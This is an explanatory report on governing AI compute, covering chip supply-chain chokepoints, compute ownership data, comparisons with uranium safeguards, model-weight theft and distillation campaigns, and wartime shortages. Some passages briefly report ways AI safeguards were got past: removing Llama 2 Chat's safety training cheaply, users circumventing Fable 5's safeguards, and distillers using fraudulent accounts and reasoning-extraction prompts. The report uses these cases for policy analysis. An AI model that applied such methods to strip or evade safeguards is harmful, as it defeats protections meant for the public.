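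SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year. The United States and its European allies can both read this traffic and exclude banks from the network, as long as they agree. Much of the internet's traffic passes through American companies and exchanges, so the United States can collect information there without its allies' consent. But it lacks the domestic institutions to order those companies to cut other countries out. A state therefore needs both a hub on its territory and the legal power to use it.

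Cloud companies can ordinarily monitor and cut off the use of chips more easily than chip makers can. Unlike SWIFT, which every payment message passes through, a chip maker handles each chip only until it is sold. After that, the maker ordinarily cannot see what the chip does or take it back, so it can refuse to supply new chips but learns little about the use of those it has already sold. A cloud company keeps the chips it rents out, so it can stop the service at any time, and its billing records show how much each customer uses.

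### The layers of the supply chain

Making an AI chip and putting it to work involves several industries, and each has its own suppliers.

| Layer | What it provides | Main suppliers | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Print circuit patterns on silicon | ASML, the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines for the most advanced chips | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | Turns designs into chips | TSMC; Samsung and Intel on a smaller scale | Taiwan; South Korea and the United States |
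| High-bandwidth memory | Feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea; the United States |
| Chip design | Specifies the processor | Nvidia; also Google, AMD and Amazon | United States |
| Data centres | House, power and connect the chips | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | United States |

ASML makes 100% of extreme-ultraviolet machines, so the formula gives an infinite cost. Nobody can buy a replacement at any price until another company learns to make one. As with machine tools, though, the result depends on how broadly the category is defined. ASML shares the market for older lithography machines with two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon, and a factory can make fairly advanced chips on those machines by exposing each layer several times, at greater cost. American companies hold half of the whole equipment market, which gives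 a factor of only 1.4 when e is 3. That figure is an average, and American companies probably have few competitors for some machines.

TSMC makes the main AI chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. A chip designer that TSMC refused could turn to Samsung or Intel, but would have to rework the design for another company's manufacturing process and might not find spare capacity. The most advanced chips therefore depend heavily on one company even though others can make them.

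High-bandwidth memory comes from three companies, two South Korean and one American. If, for illustration, each received a third of a buyer's memory spending and e were 3, South Korea alone could raise the buyer's memory costs by a factor of 1.7 and the United States alone by a factor of 1.2. Together, the two countries could stop the supply from all three companies.

*Who owns the world's compute?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that Google holds around 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and that about three-quarters of Google's compute comes from TPUs, chips it designs itself. Google's TPUs therefore make up about 19% of the total, so Nvidia's share of chip design is at most 81%, and less after subtracting the chips of AMD, Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei. At 81% and an e of 3, losing Nvidia would multiply a buyer's costs by about 2.3. This assumes that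 the buyer could get Google's chips instead. Most developers have only been able to rent them, although Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that Anthropic plans to buy a large number in 2026.

Competition between Nvidia and Google matters less to a government than to a buyer, because the United States can give orders to both companies. TSMC makes both companies' chips, so switching from one to the other does not help a buyer that TSMC refuses to supply.

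### New chips and installed chips

Shares of yearly production can differ considerably from shares of the installed stock. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the B300, a recent chip, already brings in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the H100's share has fallen below a tenth. But many H100s are still in use. An export control on new chips affects production, while a rule for cloud companies affects the installed stock.

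The market for new chips is concentrated among buyers as well as sellers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. An inspector who tracked deliveries only to those customers would have covered about half of those sales by value.

The existing stock of AI compute is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The figure is based on sales records, company accounts and analysts' estimates. It includes compute the companies own in other countries, where their data centres are also subject to local law. The estimates for China leave out smuggled chips, so the American share is somewhat too high.

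Ownership does not show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025. It measures compute in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed.

| Developer | H100 equivalents used (90% interval) | Main owners |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
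| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | SpaceX, its parent company |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, and together they account for almost half of the total used by the five companies. Their cloud providers can cut off compute they are already using. Google DeepMind uses its parent company's chips, so a regulator could not restrict its access through an outside supplier.

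The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. The Decoder puts the world's stock in Epoch's January 2026 data at more than 15 million, so they used at most roughly 40% of it. OpenAI's compute grew from about 386,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. If it had received none of the additional compute, it would have finished 2025 with only 22% of what it had. A control that acts only on new production would have a weaker effect, because a developer that rents can outbid the customers using the rest of the stock. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding faster than world compute as a whole, and that their growth would depend more directly on total chip production once they use much more of the stock. A limit on production would then slow them more.

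A buyer's existing stock also gives it time. In 1988 Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fibre essential to American missiles and rockets, announced it was closing. Ding and Dafoe report that substitutes were possible, but that certifying them would have taken longer than the remaining fibre would last, and officials negotiated to keep the company open. The test for rayon was whether the stock would last until a substitute was ready. Chips are not used up like rayon, so a developer cut off from new ones can keep using those it has, and at first loses only the ability to add more.

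### Several vetoes

Chip production depends on every layer of the industry, so a government with authority over a whole layer can stop production further down the chain by itself. The Netherlands could halt new factories for the most advanced chips by refusing to license exports of ASML's machines, and Taiwan could halt most production of AI chips by closing TSMC's factories. Neither needs American permission. But no single government can guarantee the supply, because that requires the consent of every government that controls another layer.

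Denying chips to one buyer while production continues for everyone else takes more cooperation. If the United States refuses to sell a buyer finished chips, the buyer can design its own and order them from TSMC. If Taiwan refuses as well, the buyer can try to build a factory with Dutch, Japanese and American machines. A lasting denial therefore requires the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to refuse the same buyer, each for the layers of the supply chain it controls. Farrell and Newman make the general point that states must cooperate when the hubs lie in several jurisdictions.

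Agreement between supplier countries is especially valuable and fragile within a single layer. Suppose that American companies supply a hypothetical 50% of a buyer's chip-making equipment, Japanese companies 30% and Dutch companies 19%, and that e is 3. If only the United States refuses to sell, the buyer's costs are multiplied by 1.4. If the Netherlands joins, the factor is 1.8, and if Japan joins too, it is 10. Whichever country joins last adds most of the effect, which gives it a strong bargaining position. It can also profit from staying out, because the buyer will bring it the orders the others turned down.

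Clayton and colleagues estimate power for the United States alone and for an "American Coalition" that includes the euro area, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The coalition's estimated power is far greater, and it contains all the governments needed for a chip embargo. But the calculation assumes that its members act as one, so the result is an upper limit on what they could achieve by agreement. The calculation also uses 2019 trade data, which have no separate category for AI chips.

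Members of a coalition need the same list of controlled goods, with the same technical limits, or the buyer will order whatever the most lenient member allows. They have to start their controls at about the same time, since a buyer with six months' warning can stockpile machines. They also need to exchange information about intermediaries, because a shipment may go from one member's territory to a harmless-looking company in another's. Some members will lose more sales than others and may want compensation.

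The United States has more influence over the other countries in the supply chain than the table of layers suggests. ASML's machines contain a light source made in California, and chip factories everywhere use American equipment and design software, so the US government can threaten to cut off foreign companies from something they need. A country that controls several related inputs can also threaten to withdraw them together, which Clayton and colleagues argue makes each threat more powerful. When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, it used its position in world finance to penalise foreign companies, including some with no presence in America, despite protests from European allies. The same method can bring a supply chain that several countries can each block closer to control by one country, but it also gives allied companies a reason to look for non-American parts.

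## Comparing compute and software with physical inputs

A government with authority over the suppliers of an input must still be able to find the input, keep it from particular users and measure how much each user has. Sastry and colleagues call these properties detectability, excludability and quantifiability, and argue that compute has all three to an unusual degree. They compare compute with enriched uranium, which governments have tracked for decades, and with software, which is much harder to control.

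### Three tests

Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI, and the resulting trained model, as high, medium or low on each property. The table gives their ratings with brief reasons and adds enriched uranium on the same scale.

| Input | Can it be seen? | Can it be withheld? | Can it be counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Medium: it is radioactive, but a plant that makes it can be small | High: a buyer needs the metal itself | High: inspectors can weigh it and measure its enrichment |
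| AI chips | High: in large numbers they fill big buildings and draw a lot of power | High: the owner can refuse to sell or rent them | High: they are separate objects with known speeds |
| Model weights | Low: they are a file on a disk | Medium: easy before anyone else has a copy, impossible after publication | Low: nobody knows how many copies exist |
| Algorithms | Low: they exist in code and in people's heads | Low: a reader cannot unlearn a published method | Medium: researchers can estimate how much compute a method saves |
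| Data | Low: they are files too, often public ones | Medium: owners can keep private data private | Medium: the amount is easy to measure, the usefulness is not |

Large concentrations of compute are easier to detect than small ones. A data centre for leading AI models can cover several football fields, and its owner needs building permits and a very large supply of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the world had only about 140 data centres with a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. By contrast, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, training BLOOM, an open-weight language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. This is an average of 150 kilowatts, which a large supermarket can draw.

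Finding the building doesn't show what the chips inside are doing. Software that monitors power use, network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on users who disguise their work. It could also raise many false alarms about honest users. Suppose one job in a hundred is AI training, and the software classifies 95% of each kind of job correctly. Out of 10,000 jobs, it would flag 95 of the 100 training jobs and 495 of the others, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. That may be acceptable if an inspector can follow up 590 flags, but not if each flag automatically cuts a customer off.

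Chips are easy to withhold because whoever has a chip can refuse to share it, and because two customers cannot both use its full capacity at once. A hacker who breaks into a data centre to use its chips loses access when the owner notices, whereas a hacker who copies a file still has the copy.

Chips are easier to count than the operations they have performed. An inspector who knows that a developer ran 20,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, can calculate that they performed at most 1.6 × 10^26 operations. Developers often get between 30% and 50% of the peak speed, so the likely total is 4.7 to 7.8 × 10^25. A training run above 10^26 operations on those chips is therefore unlikely, but the inspector can rule out only one above 1.6 × 10^26. The inspector also can't tell from the total whether the developer trained one large model or fifty small ones,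 and legal duties often depend on which. For example, the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

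The ratings for software hide more variation than those for chips. The "medium" rating for withholding trained models averages two very different situations. A developer can refuse any customer while it keeps the weights on its own servers, but not after it has published them. The same is true of methods, which can be secret or published. Legal owners of data also can't always control how it is used. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that the American developers are widely accused of training on other people's data without permission.

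### What carries over from uranium

Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. To make reactor fuel or a bomb, a plant has to raise that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Sastry and colleagues compare this process, called enrichment, with training an AI model. Both are long and expensive, and both can serve civil or dangerous purposes. In this comparison, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

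Nuclear controls depend heavily on bookkeeping. Inspectors regularly work out for each plant:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

If the result is larger than measurement errors can explain, somebody may have diverted uranium. The method works because uranium doesn't multiply. Chips don't either, so an inspector could account for them the same way. If a data centre starts the year with 50,000 chips, receives 8,000, sells 3,000 and has 54,200 at the end, then 800 are missing. Chips are easier to account for than uranium because they can be counted individually and a manufacturer can give each one a unique identifier.

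The supply chain for chips is also narrower than the one for nuclear-related goods. Some steps in making advanced chips have only one supplier, while Sastry and colleagues report that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, tries to control.

Chips are not radioactive, so port detectors cannot pick them out of a shipment, and inspectors cannot use the chemical and radiation measurements on which nuclear safeguards depend. But a large training run is probably easier to notice than the enrichment of uranium for a bomb, because it uses far more electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb. Producing that amount at 90% enrichment from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, if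 the plant's waste is still 0.3% uranium-235. Modern centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per unit, or about 270,000 kilowatt-hours for one bomb. A cluster of 20,000 AI chips drawing 25 megawatts uses that much in about eleven hours. Iran built an enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow that became public only in 2009.

Sastry and colleagues partly credit the nuclear regime for the fact that no terrorist has ever used a nuclear weapon. They acknowledge that North Korea built its weapons partly through illegal networks, and that the regime developed over decades, mostly in response to crises. It is hard to say how much of the success comes from the controls and how much from the difficulty of building a bomb.

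### Where the comparison fails

Physics fixes how much enrichment a bomb needs. A better centrifuge does the work faster or with less electricity, but enriching uranium to 90% still takes the same number of separative work units. Better AI chips are like better centrifuges, but better algorithms have no equivalent in enrichment, because they reduce the number of operations a given capability requires.

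Nuclear analysts use the term "breakout time" for the minimum time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It is the work required divided by the capacity to do it. A plant that can do 10,000 separative work units a year would need a little over six months to do 5,400, and that holds as long as the plant stays the same. Similarly, 20,000 leading chips from 2023 running at full speed need 58 days to perform 10^26 operations. If better methods halved the operations needed for the same capability, the same chips would need 29 days, but an inspector would see no change in the hardware.

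An inspector can also tell from a sample of uranium what it is suited for. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons designers want around 90%. The gap is smaller than those percentages suggest, because fuel at 4.5% has already received about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%, but an inspector who finds uranium at 60% still has reason to demand an explanation. Nothing measurable about an AI chip shows whether it will translate documents or help to write malware, and the same chip can do both. Inspectors of compute therefore have to ask what people are doing with it, which is more intrusive than testing a material.

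Unlike reactor fuel, chips are not used up, so a chip that drops out of the records this year can still train models three years from now. A register therefore has to track each chip throughout its working life, and old gaps in the register remain dangerous.

A developer can rent chips in another country and bring the trained model home over the internet. A rule that requires licences for chip exports does not prevent this unless it also covers cloud services. A country can similarly pay a foreign plant to enrich its uranium, but the uranium has to come back by ship or lorry, and customs officers can inspect it.

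The most serious difference between uranium enrichment and AI training is the product. An enrichment plant produces enriched uranium, and if someone steals some, the inventory comes up short. Training produces a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Nuclear inspectors can therefore track both the machines and their product, while compute inspectors can track only the machines.

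People can copy bomb designs as easily as model weights. Sastry and colleagues cite historical research showing that access to such information is often not enough to produce a weapon, because a state with a design still needs the fissile material. Model weights, by contrast, are the product of training, which is the expensive step, so anyone who downloads them can skip it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also gives reasons to doubt that an agency modelled on the IAEA would work as well for AI, because software spreads easily and the field changes quickly. It argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety those restrictions are meant to protect, but accepts that limits can reduce real risks when capabilities are extreme.

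### Why nobody can call a copy back

The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. A terabyte fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit internet connection.

A developer that wanted to give up a dangerous model could delete its copies, but it could not prove to a rival government that it had deleted all of them. Training a large model stores many copies of the weights on different chips and saves the state of the run at intervals, so many copies exist before anyone decides that the model is dangerous. Tamper-proof logs would help, but Barnett points out that someone might still extract the weights from the hardware through side channels, such as its power use or electromagnetic emissions. The developer could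 do this more easily than an outsider. An inspector who arrives after training also cannot know whether someone has already moved a copy elsewhere. Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem.

Uranium is easier to account for than software. After South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, IAEA inspectors could compare the enriched uranium it declared with the operating records of the plant that had produced it. They could not be certain that the records were complete, but holding back enough uranium for one bomb would have left a shortfall of many kilograms.

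Methods are even harder to withdraw. In the 1970s the United States government tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption method that lets strangers exchange secret messages. Sastry and colleagues cite this case to show how little a government can do about an algorithm once people know it. Patents, contracts and criminal law discourage some users, but Sastry and colleagues worry that these measures mainly disadvantage domestic and law-abiding users.

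Chip leaks are also more limited in effect than software leaks. If smugglers divert 5% of the world's chips, the recipients get 5% of the world's compute. But a single leaked copy of a model gives the whole model to the recipient and to everyone the recipient shares it with.

### Training a model and running it

Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the trained model. The number needed to run it depends mainly on memory, because the chips have to hold the model's weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen can hold a terabyte of weights. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so this takes two servers, or sixteen chips. The newer B300 has 288 gigabytes, so four are enough. In both cases, the chips also need some memory for the user's text.

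The difference in the number of operations is much larger. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a short piece of text. Two of these go into predicting the text and about four into working out how to adjust the weight. Running the model takes only the first two. If developers train a model on 15 trillion tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about one part in 45 billion of the training compute. A group that wants a few thousand answers hardly needs any compute at all. But a service that produces a billion such answers a day uses as much compute as the training run every 45 days. (Some models use only part of their weights for each token, which lowers both figures in the same proportion.)

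Someone who copies a trained model avoids the cost of training it but still needs chips to run it, and how much that limits them depends on what they want to do. At sixteen chips per copy, the cluster that trained the model could run between about 600 and 6,000 copies, while a thief with two servers could run one. One copy can handle many requests at once, which would be plenty for a criminal group looking for weaknesses in a bank's software, but not enough to serve a whole country or replace thousands of researchers.

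Barnett concludes that governments should concentrate on training. If a dangerous model already exists, they would have to monitor even the small clusters that could run it, which is far harder than monitoring the few places that could train it. Restricting training is also less disruptive because governments can let people keep using existing models that are not dangerous.

### Release, theft and distillation

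The simplest way for a capability to spread beyond the developers with the most compute is for them to publish the model. People who download an open-weight model need none of the compute used to train it, and very little to modify it. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta published in 2023. The modified model answered the vast majority of harmful requests. Users of an open-weight model still need chips to run it, and they depend on the developer to publish the next model.

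Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that many leading Chinese models are open-weight, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep theirs closed. Restricting American models therefore doesn't limit capabilities that Chinese developers have already published. American developers also benefit from these open-weight models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines generated early training data using several other developers' models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

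Someone who steals a model's weights can use them as if the developer had released them, and theft can also expose models the developer never meant to publish. Limiting the number of people with access helps only if all of them are careful. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop a leak that has reached only a small group, but would find it extremely difficult to check that nobody in the group had made another copy. A thief still needs chips to run the model, and stealing it doesn't provide the cluster or staff needed to train its successor.

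Distillation doesn't require the weights, only a stronger model's answers to many requests. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), by September 2026 Anthropic had also attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, through just over 3,500 accounts. That is about 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with fewer than 700 in the earlier case. Each request included the same instruction to make Claude write out its reasoning.

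Three American security agencies made similar accusations that month. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their strategy. The Chinese government rejects the accusations, as Tom's Hardware reports, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in making them. It seems likely that large-scale distillation took place, but it is much less clear how much it improved the companies' models. The agencies infer its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show only how much the companies wanted the answers.

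The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after DeepSeek had published both. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, or the list may be wrong.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was more cautious in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. He called the gains "meaningful" but said the company could not quantify them precisely. In his account, distillation mainly transfers the results of reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model that has finished its main training run attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Distillation therefore saves the compute and research that stage would require. He added that advanced chips still "very much matter".

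A rough calculation supports him. The agencies describe billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which suggests roughly 1,000 tokens per exchange. At that length, 151 million exchanges would provide about 150 billion tokens, or 1% of the text in a training run of 15 trillion tokens. This text may be very valuable, but a model must already be capable to learn much from it. The distiller must either train that model on its own chips or start from one that someone else has published. It also needs chips to serve its customers, and continued access to stronger models if it wants to keep up.

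### The case for controlling software

A developer can still control its software while it has the only copy. It can keep a model's weights on its own servers, or on those of a cloud provider it trusts, and let customers use the model over the internet without giving them a copy.

The United States government tested this kind of control in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the order followed a warning that users could get around those safeguards, and that it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first major American use of export-control law against AI models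 themselves. Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers. About two weeks later, the government let around 100 American organisations use Mythos again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted all restrictions on June 30.

This is good evidence that a government can withdraw a model and readmit selected users, as long as the model runs only on servers its developer controls. The government could not have done the same with an open-weight model. This kind of control can also be crude, since an order about foreigners cut off American customers too. Withdrawal affected only future use, because customers kept the answers they had already received.

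Remote access still gives users a model's answers, which they can use to train their own models through distillation. Developers can make this harder by hiding the model's reasoning, looking for suspicious accounts and, as the American agencies recommend, subtly altering the answers they give to suspected distillers, although such alterations will sometimes spoil the answers of innocent customers. The results so far are mixed. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills, found its defences too strong and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Yet the agencies claim that Moonshot extracted significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Some foreign developers also buy records of other people's conversations with the models through legitimate accounts, which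 a developer can hardly detect.

The weights should be easier to protect, because they are much larger than the answers. Suppose a service sends out 100 million four-kilobyte answers a day, or 400 gigabytes in total, and the developer monitors and limits the data leaving its servers. A thief who disguised stolen data as a tenth of that traffic would need 25 days to get out a terabyte of weights. Compressing the weights would shorten the time, and an employee who can walk out with a drive avoids the limit. But a developer can at least see and restrict the routes the file might leave by.

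Secrecy about methods gives weaker protection. Sastry and colleagues expected leading companies to publish less about their algorithms, and contrasted OpenAI's openness about GPT-2 with its reluctance to share details of GPT-4. But researchers take what they know with them when they change employers, and others may discover the same methods independently.

All these protections also become weaker as more developers reach the same capability, because even perfect security at one developer does not reduce the risk from the others. If five companies have comparable models, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of publishing its weights or having them stolen, the chance that all five sets stay private is 59% over one year and 21% over three.

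## Predicting how those denied the input will respond

A government that can find, count and withhold an input still has to guess what the people it refuses will do next. Wartime governments made this guess whenever they blockaded ports or bombed factories, and they often overestimated the damage.

### Why shortages disappoint the people who cause them

The American economist Mancur Olson tried to explain this in the early 1960s, in an article on Allied bombing and a book on British food, *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage*. As VoxEU summarises his argument, planners asked which goods an enemy needed when they should have asked which uses of those goods it needed. Grain is made into bread, which keeps people alive, but also into biscuits and pig feed, so a country that loses a third of its grain gives up biscuits before bread. Users keep what remains for its most important purposes, use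 it sparingly, and substitute other goods where they can. Olson therefore held that no good is indispensable in itself, although some of its uses may be.

Britain's wartime food supply was his main evidence. Before the Second World War, Britain imported nearly two-thirds of its calories. By 1942 it was importing food at half the rate of the war's first months, yet the calories eaten per person had hardly changed. The government never rationed bread or potatoes during the war, and the civilian death rate was lower in 1942 than in 1939. Some poorer countries that had grown almost all their own food went hungry, partly because they had fewer luxuries to give up.

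The claim that no good is indispensable is hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that the user needed more time or money. Olson's own claim was narrower. He expected disruption to fail mainly when the economy was rich and lost only part of its supply. A clear counterexample to that claim would be a rich economy that lost part of an input, had plenty of dispensable uses for it, and still lost about the same share of its most valued output as of the input.

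A simple calculation shows why partial cuts do so little. Suppose a user has a stock equal to S months of normal consumption. A share e of normal consumption goes to uses the user will not give up, and a share r of normal supply still arrives. If r is at least e, the essential uses never suffer. Otherwise the stock protects them for

S / (e − r) months

With six months of stock and 70% of consumption going to essential uses, the results are as follows.

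| Share of normal supply still arriving | Months until essential uses suffer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.6 |
| 25% | 13 |
| 50% | 30 |
| 70% or more | Never |

Economising lowers e and makes the stock last longer. The control harms the user's top priorities only if the stock runs out before a substitute arrives.

### Explosives and ball bearings

Ding and Dafoe note that Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates when the First World War began. The British navy controlled the sea route from Chile to Germany. German officials feared that their army would run out of explosives in the spring of 1915, but it fought until November 1918.

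The chemical company BASF had been making ammonia from nitrogen in the air since 1913, using a process that Fritz Haber invented and Carl Bosch scaled up. Explosives require nitric acid, so BASF had to convert ammonia into acid on a scale nobody had tried. It managed this by about May 1915, nine months into the war, and opened a much larger ammonia plant at Leuna in 1917. In the meantime, the army relied on existing stocks, nitrates captured in Belgium, and other processes. Farmers bore much of the burden, because nitrogen used in shells could not go into fertiliser, and harvests fell. Ding and Dafoe think that without synthetic nitrogen Germany might have lost the war much earlier.

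The case supports Olson, but Germany was lucky that it was already making ammonia at high pressure, the hardest step, commercially before the blockade. A comparable country today would already be running a small commercial factory with its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines when it lost access to advanced AI chips. The nitrate case offers little guidance about a country that has to invent the equivalent of those machines.

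In 1943 the American air force bombed the plants around Schweinfurt that made about half of Germany's ball bearings, which reduce friction in almost anything that turns. The planners expected the loss to cripple arms production because they assumed that each tank or aircraft engine needed a fixed number of bearings, which in effect meant an elasticity of substitution of zero.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey used captured German records to assess the results. According to its summary, in Air University Press's *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987), Schweinfurt's bearing output in September 1943 was 35% of its level before the first raid. If plants elsewhere kept working normally, Germany lost about a third of its total bearing output. The Survey found no evidence that the raids measurably affected essential war production.

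German factories had substantial stocks of bearings, and engineers redesigned equipment to take other types. Many machines had used ball bearings where plain bearings would do, so far fewer uses were essential than the planners supposed. The bombs also damaged buildings more than the machine tools inside them. An official with unlimited priority for labour and materials dispersed the industry, and output was back to its earlier level by the autumn of 1944. Labour also moved to where it was most needed. A member of the Survey recalls in American Heritage's *Bombs Away* (2024) that after the great British raids on Hamburg, workers from banks, shops and restaurants became available to the shipyards.

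This does not prove that Germany could have fought without bearings. The Survey agreed with the planners that an adequate supply was indispensable. But the Allies dropped only 0.5 per cent of their bomb tonnage on the bearing industry, and after losing 62 of 228 bombers on one day in October 1943, they did not bomb Schweinfurt again for four months.

The Allies treated synthetic oil differently. From May 1944, their bombers attacked the plants again each time the Germans repaired them. Monthly output fell from 316,000 tons to 17,000 in September, and stocks were practically gone within six months. The Allies needed 22 attacks to hold Leuna, by then the largest plant, to an average of 9% of capacity. In December the German army launched its Ardennes offensive without enough fuel to complete it, counting on capturing Allied supplies. Olson cited the oil campaign as a case where substitution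 had reached its limits, since synthetic oil was itself a substitute and the cut in supply was almost total.

The oil plants also made most of Germany's nitrogen, so the same raids show how much of a shortage reallocation can cover. Monthly nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tons to 20,000. The government cut off farms, which had been getting 54% of the nitrogen, but that still left everyone else with at most 58% of what they had before. Factories began filling shells with a mixture of explosive and rock salt. BASF had built Leuna in the previous war so that Germany could do without Chilean nitrates, and a generation later two plants made 60% of the country's synthetic nitrogen.

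Reallocation would be just as important in a shortage of AI chips. Suppose a country has a million chips and its government cares most about one training run that needs 100,000. A control that removed 80% of the country's chips would leave 200,000, so the government could still do the run if it were willing to take chips from banks, advertisers and universities. The control could still limit how many people used the finished model, or how many other models the country trained. The bearing raids are weaker evidence about how long it takes to build a new industry, because German companies were repairing factories they had designed and run themselves.

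### Cornering uranium ore

According to Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), the United States and Britain formed the Trust in 1944 to acquire rights to uranium and thorium ore around the world, partly to supply their own atomic bomb programme and partly to deny ore to the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who also ran the Manhattan Project, chaired the Trust, and his staff collected information on deposits in more than fifty countries. In 1945 Belgium gave the Trust exclusive rights to the output of Shinkolobwe, a mine in the Congo, and Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their ore from the Soviet Union.

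Groves (1945) reported the result to the Secretary of War in a secret letter that December. The Trust's group of nations controlled 97% of uranium output from the countries then producing it. But Groves also counted large deposits of poor ore that somebody might develop over ten years or more if cost didn't matter. The group controlled only 35% of those, and the Soviet Union and Argentina had the rest. He described Soviet ore as far inferior and thought it would probably be unavailable unless the Soviet government completely disregarded the cost of production.

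The Soviet government did disregard it. According to *Soviet uranium boosters* in Physics Today, the country had no significant uranium mining in June 1941 and had not located any promising deposits. After the war it got most of its early ore from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and sent geologists across its own territory. Yuli Khariton, a physicist who went to Germany in 1945, recalled finding more than 100 tons of uranium oxide there, about what Groves regarded as the minimum working stock for an atomic project. By 1948 Soviet-controlled mines produced enough for industrial-scale enrichment. The first Soviet bomb exploded on 29 August 1949, about five years after the Trust began work.

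The CIA's best guess that summer had been mid-1953. In *CIA Missed Stalins Bomb*, Steury gives this failure as the main reason the office responsible was broken up. The mistake concerned Soviet industry and expertise as well as ore. As late as 1948, Groves was telling magazine readers that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry, skilled workers and scientists to match the Manhattan Project.

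The Trust may still have caused some delay. The Soviet Union achieved its first chain reaction in December 1946, but its first production reactor did not work satisfactorily until autumn 1948, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Soviets had enough ore by around that time, which is consistent with the shortage having caused a delay. But Soviet scientists were also having trouble producing plutonium and separating isotopes, so more ore might not have brought the bomb any sooner.

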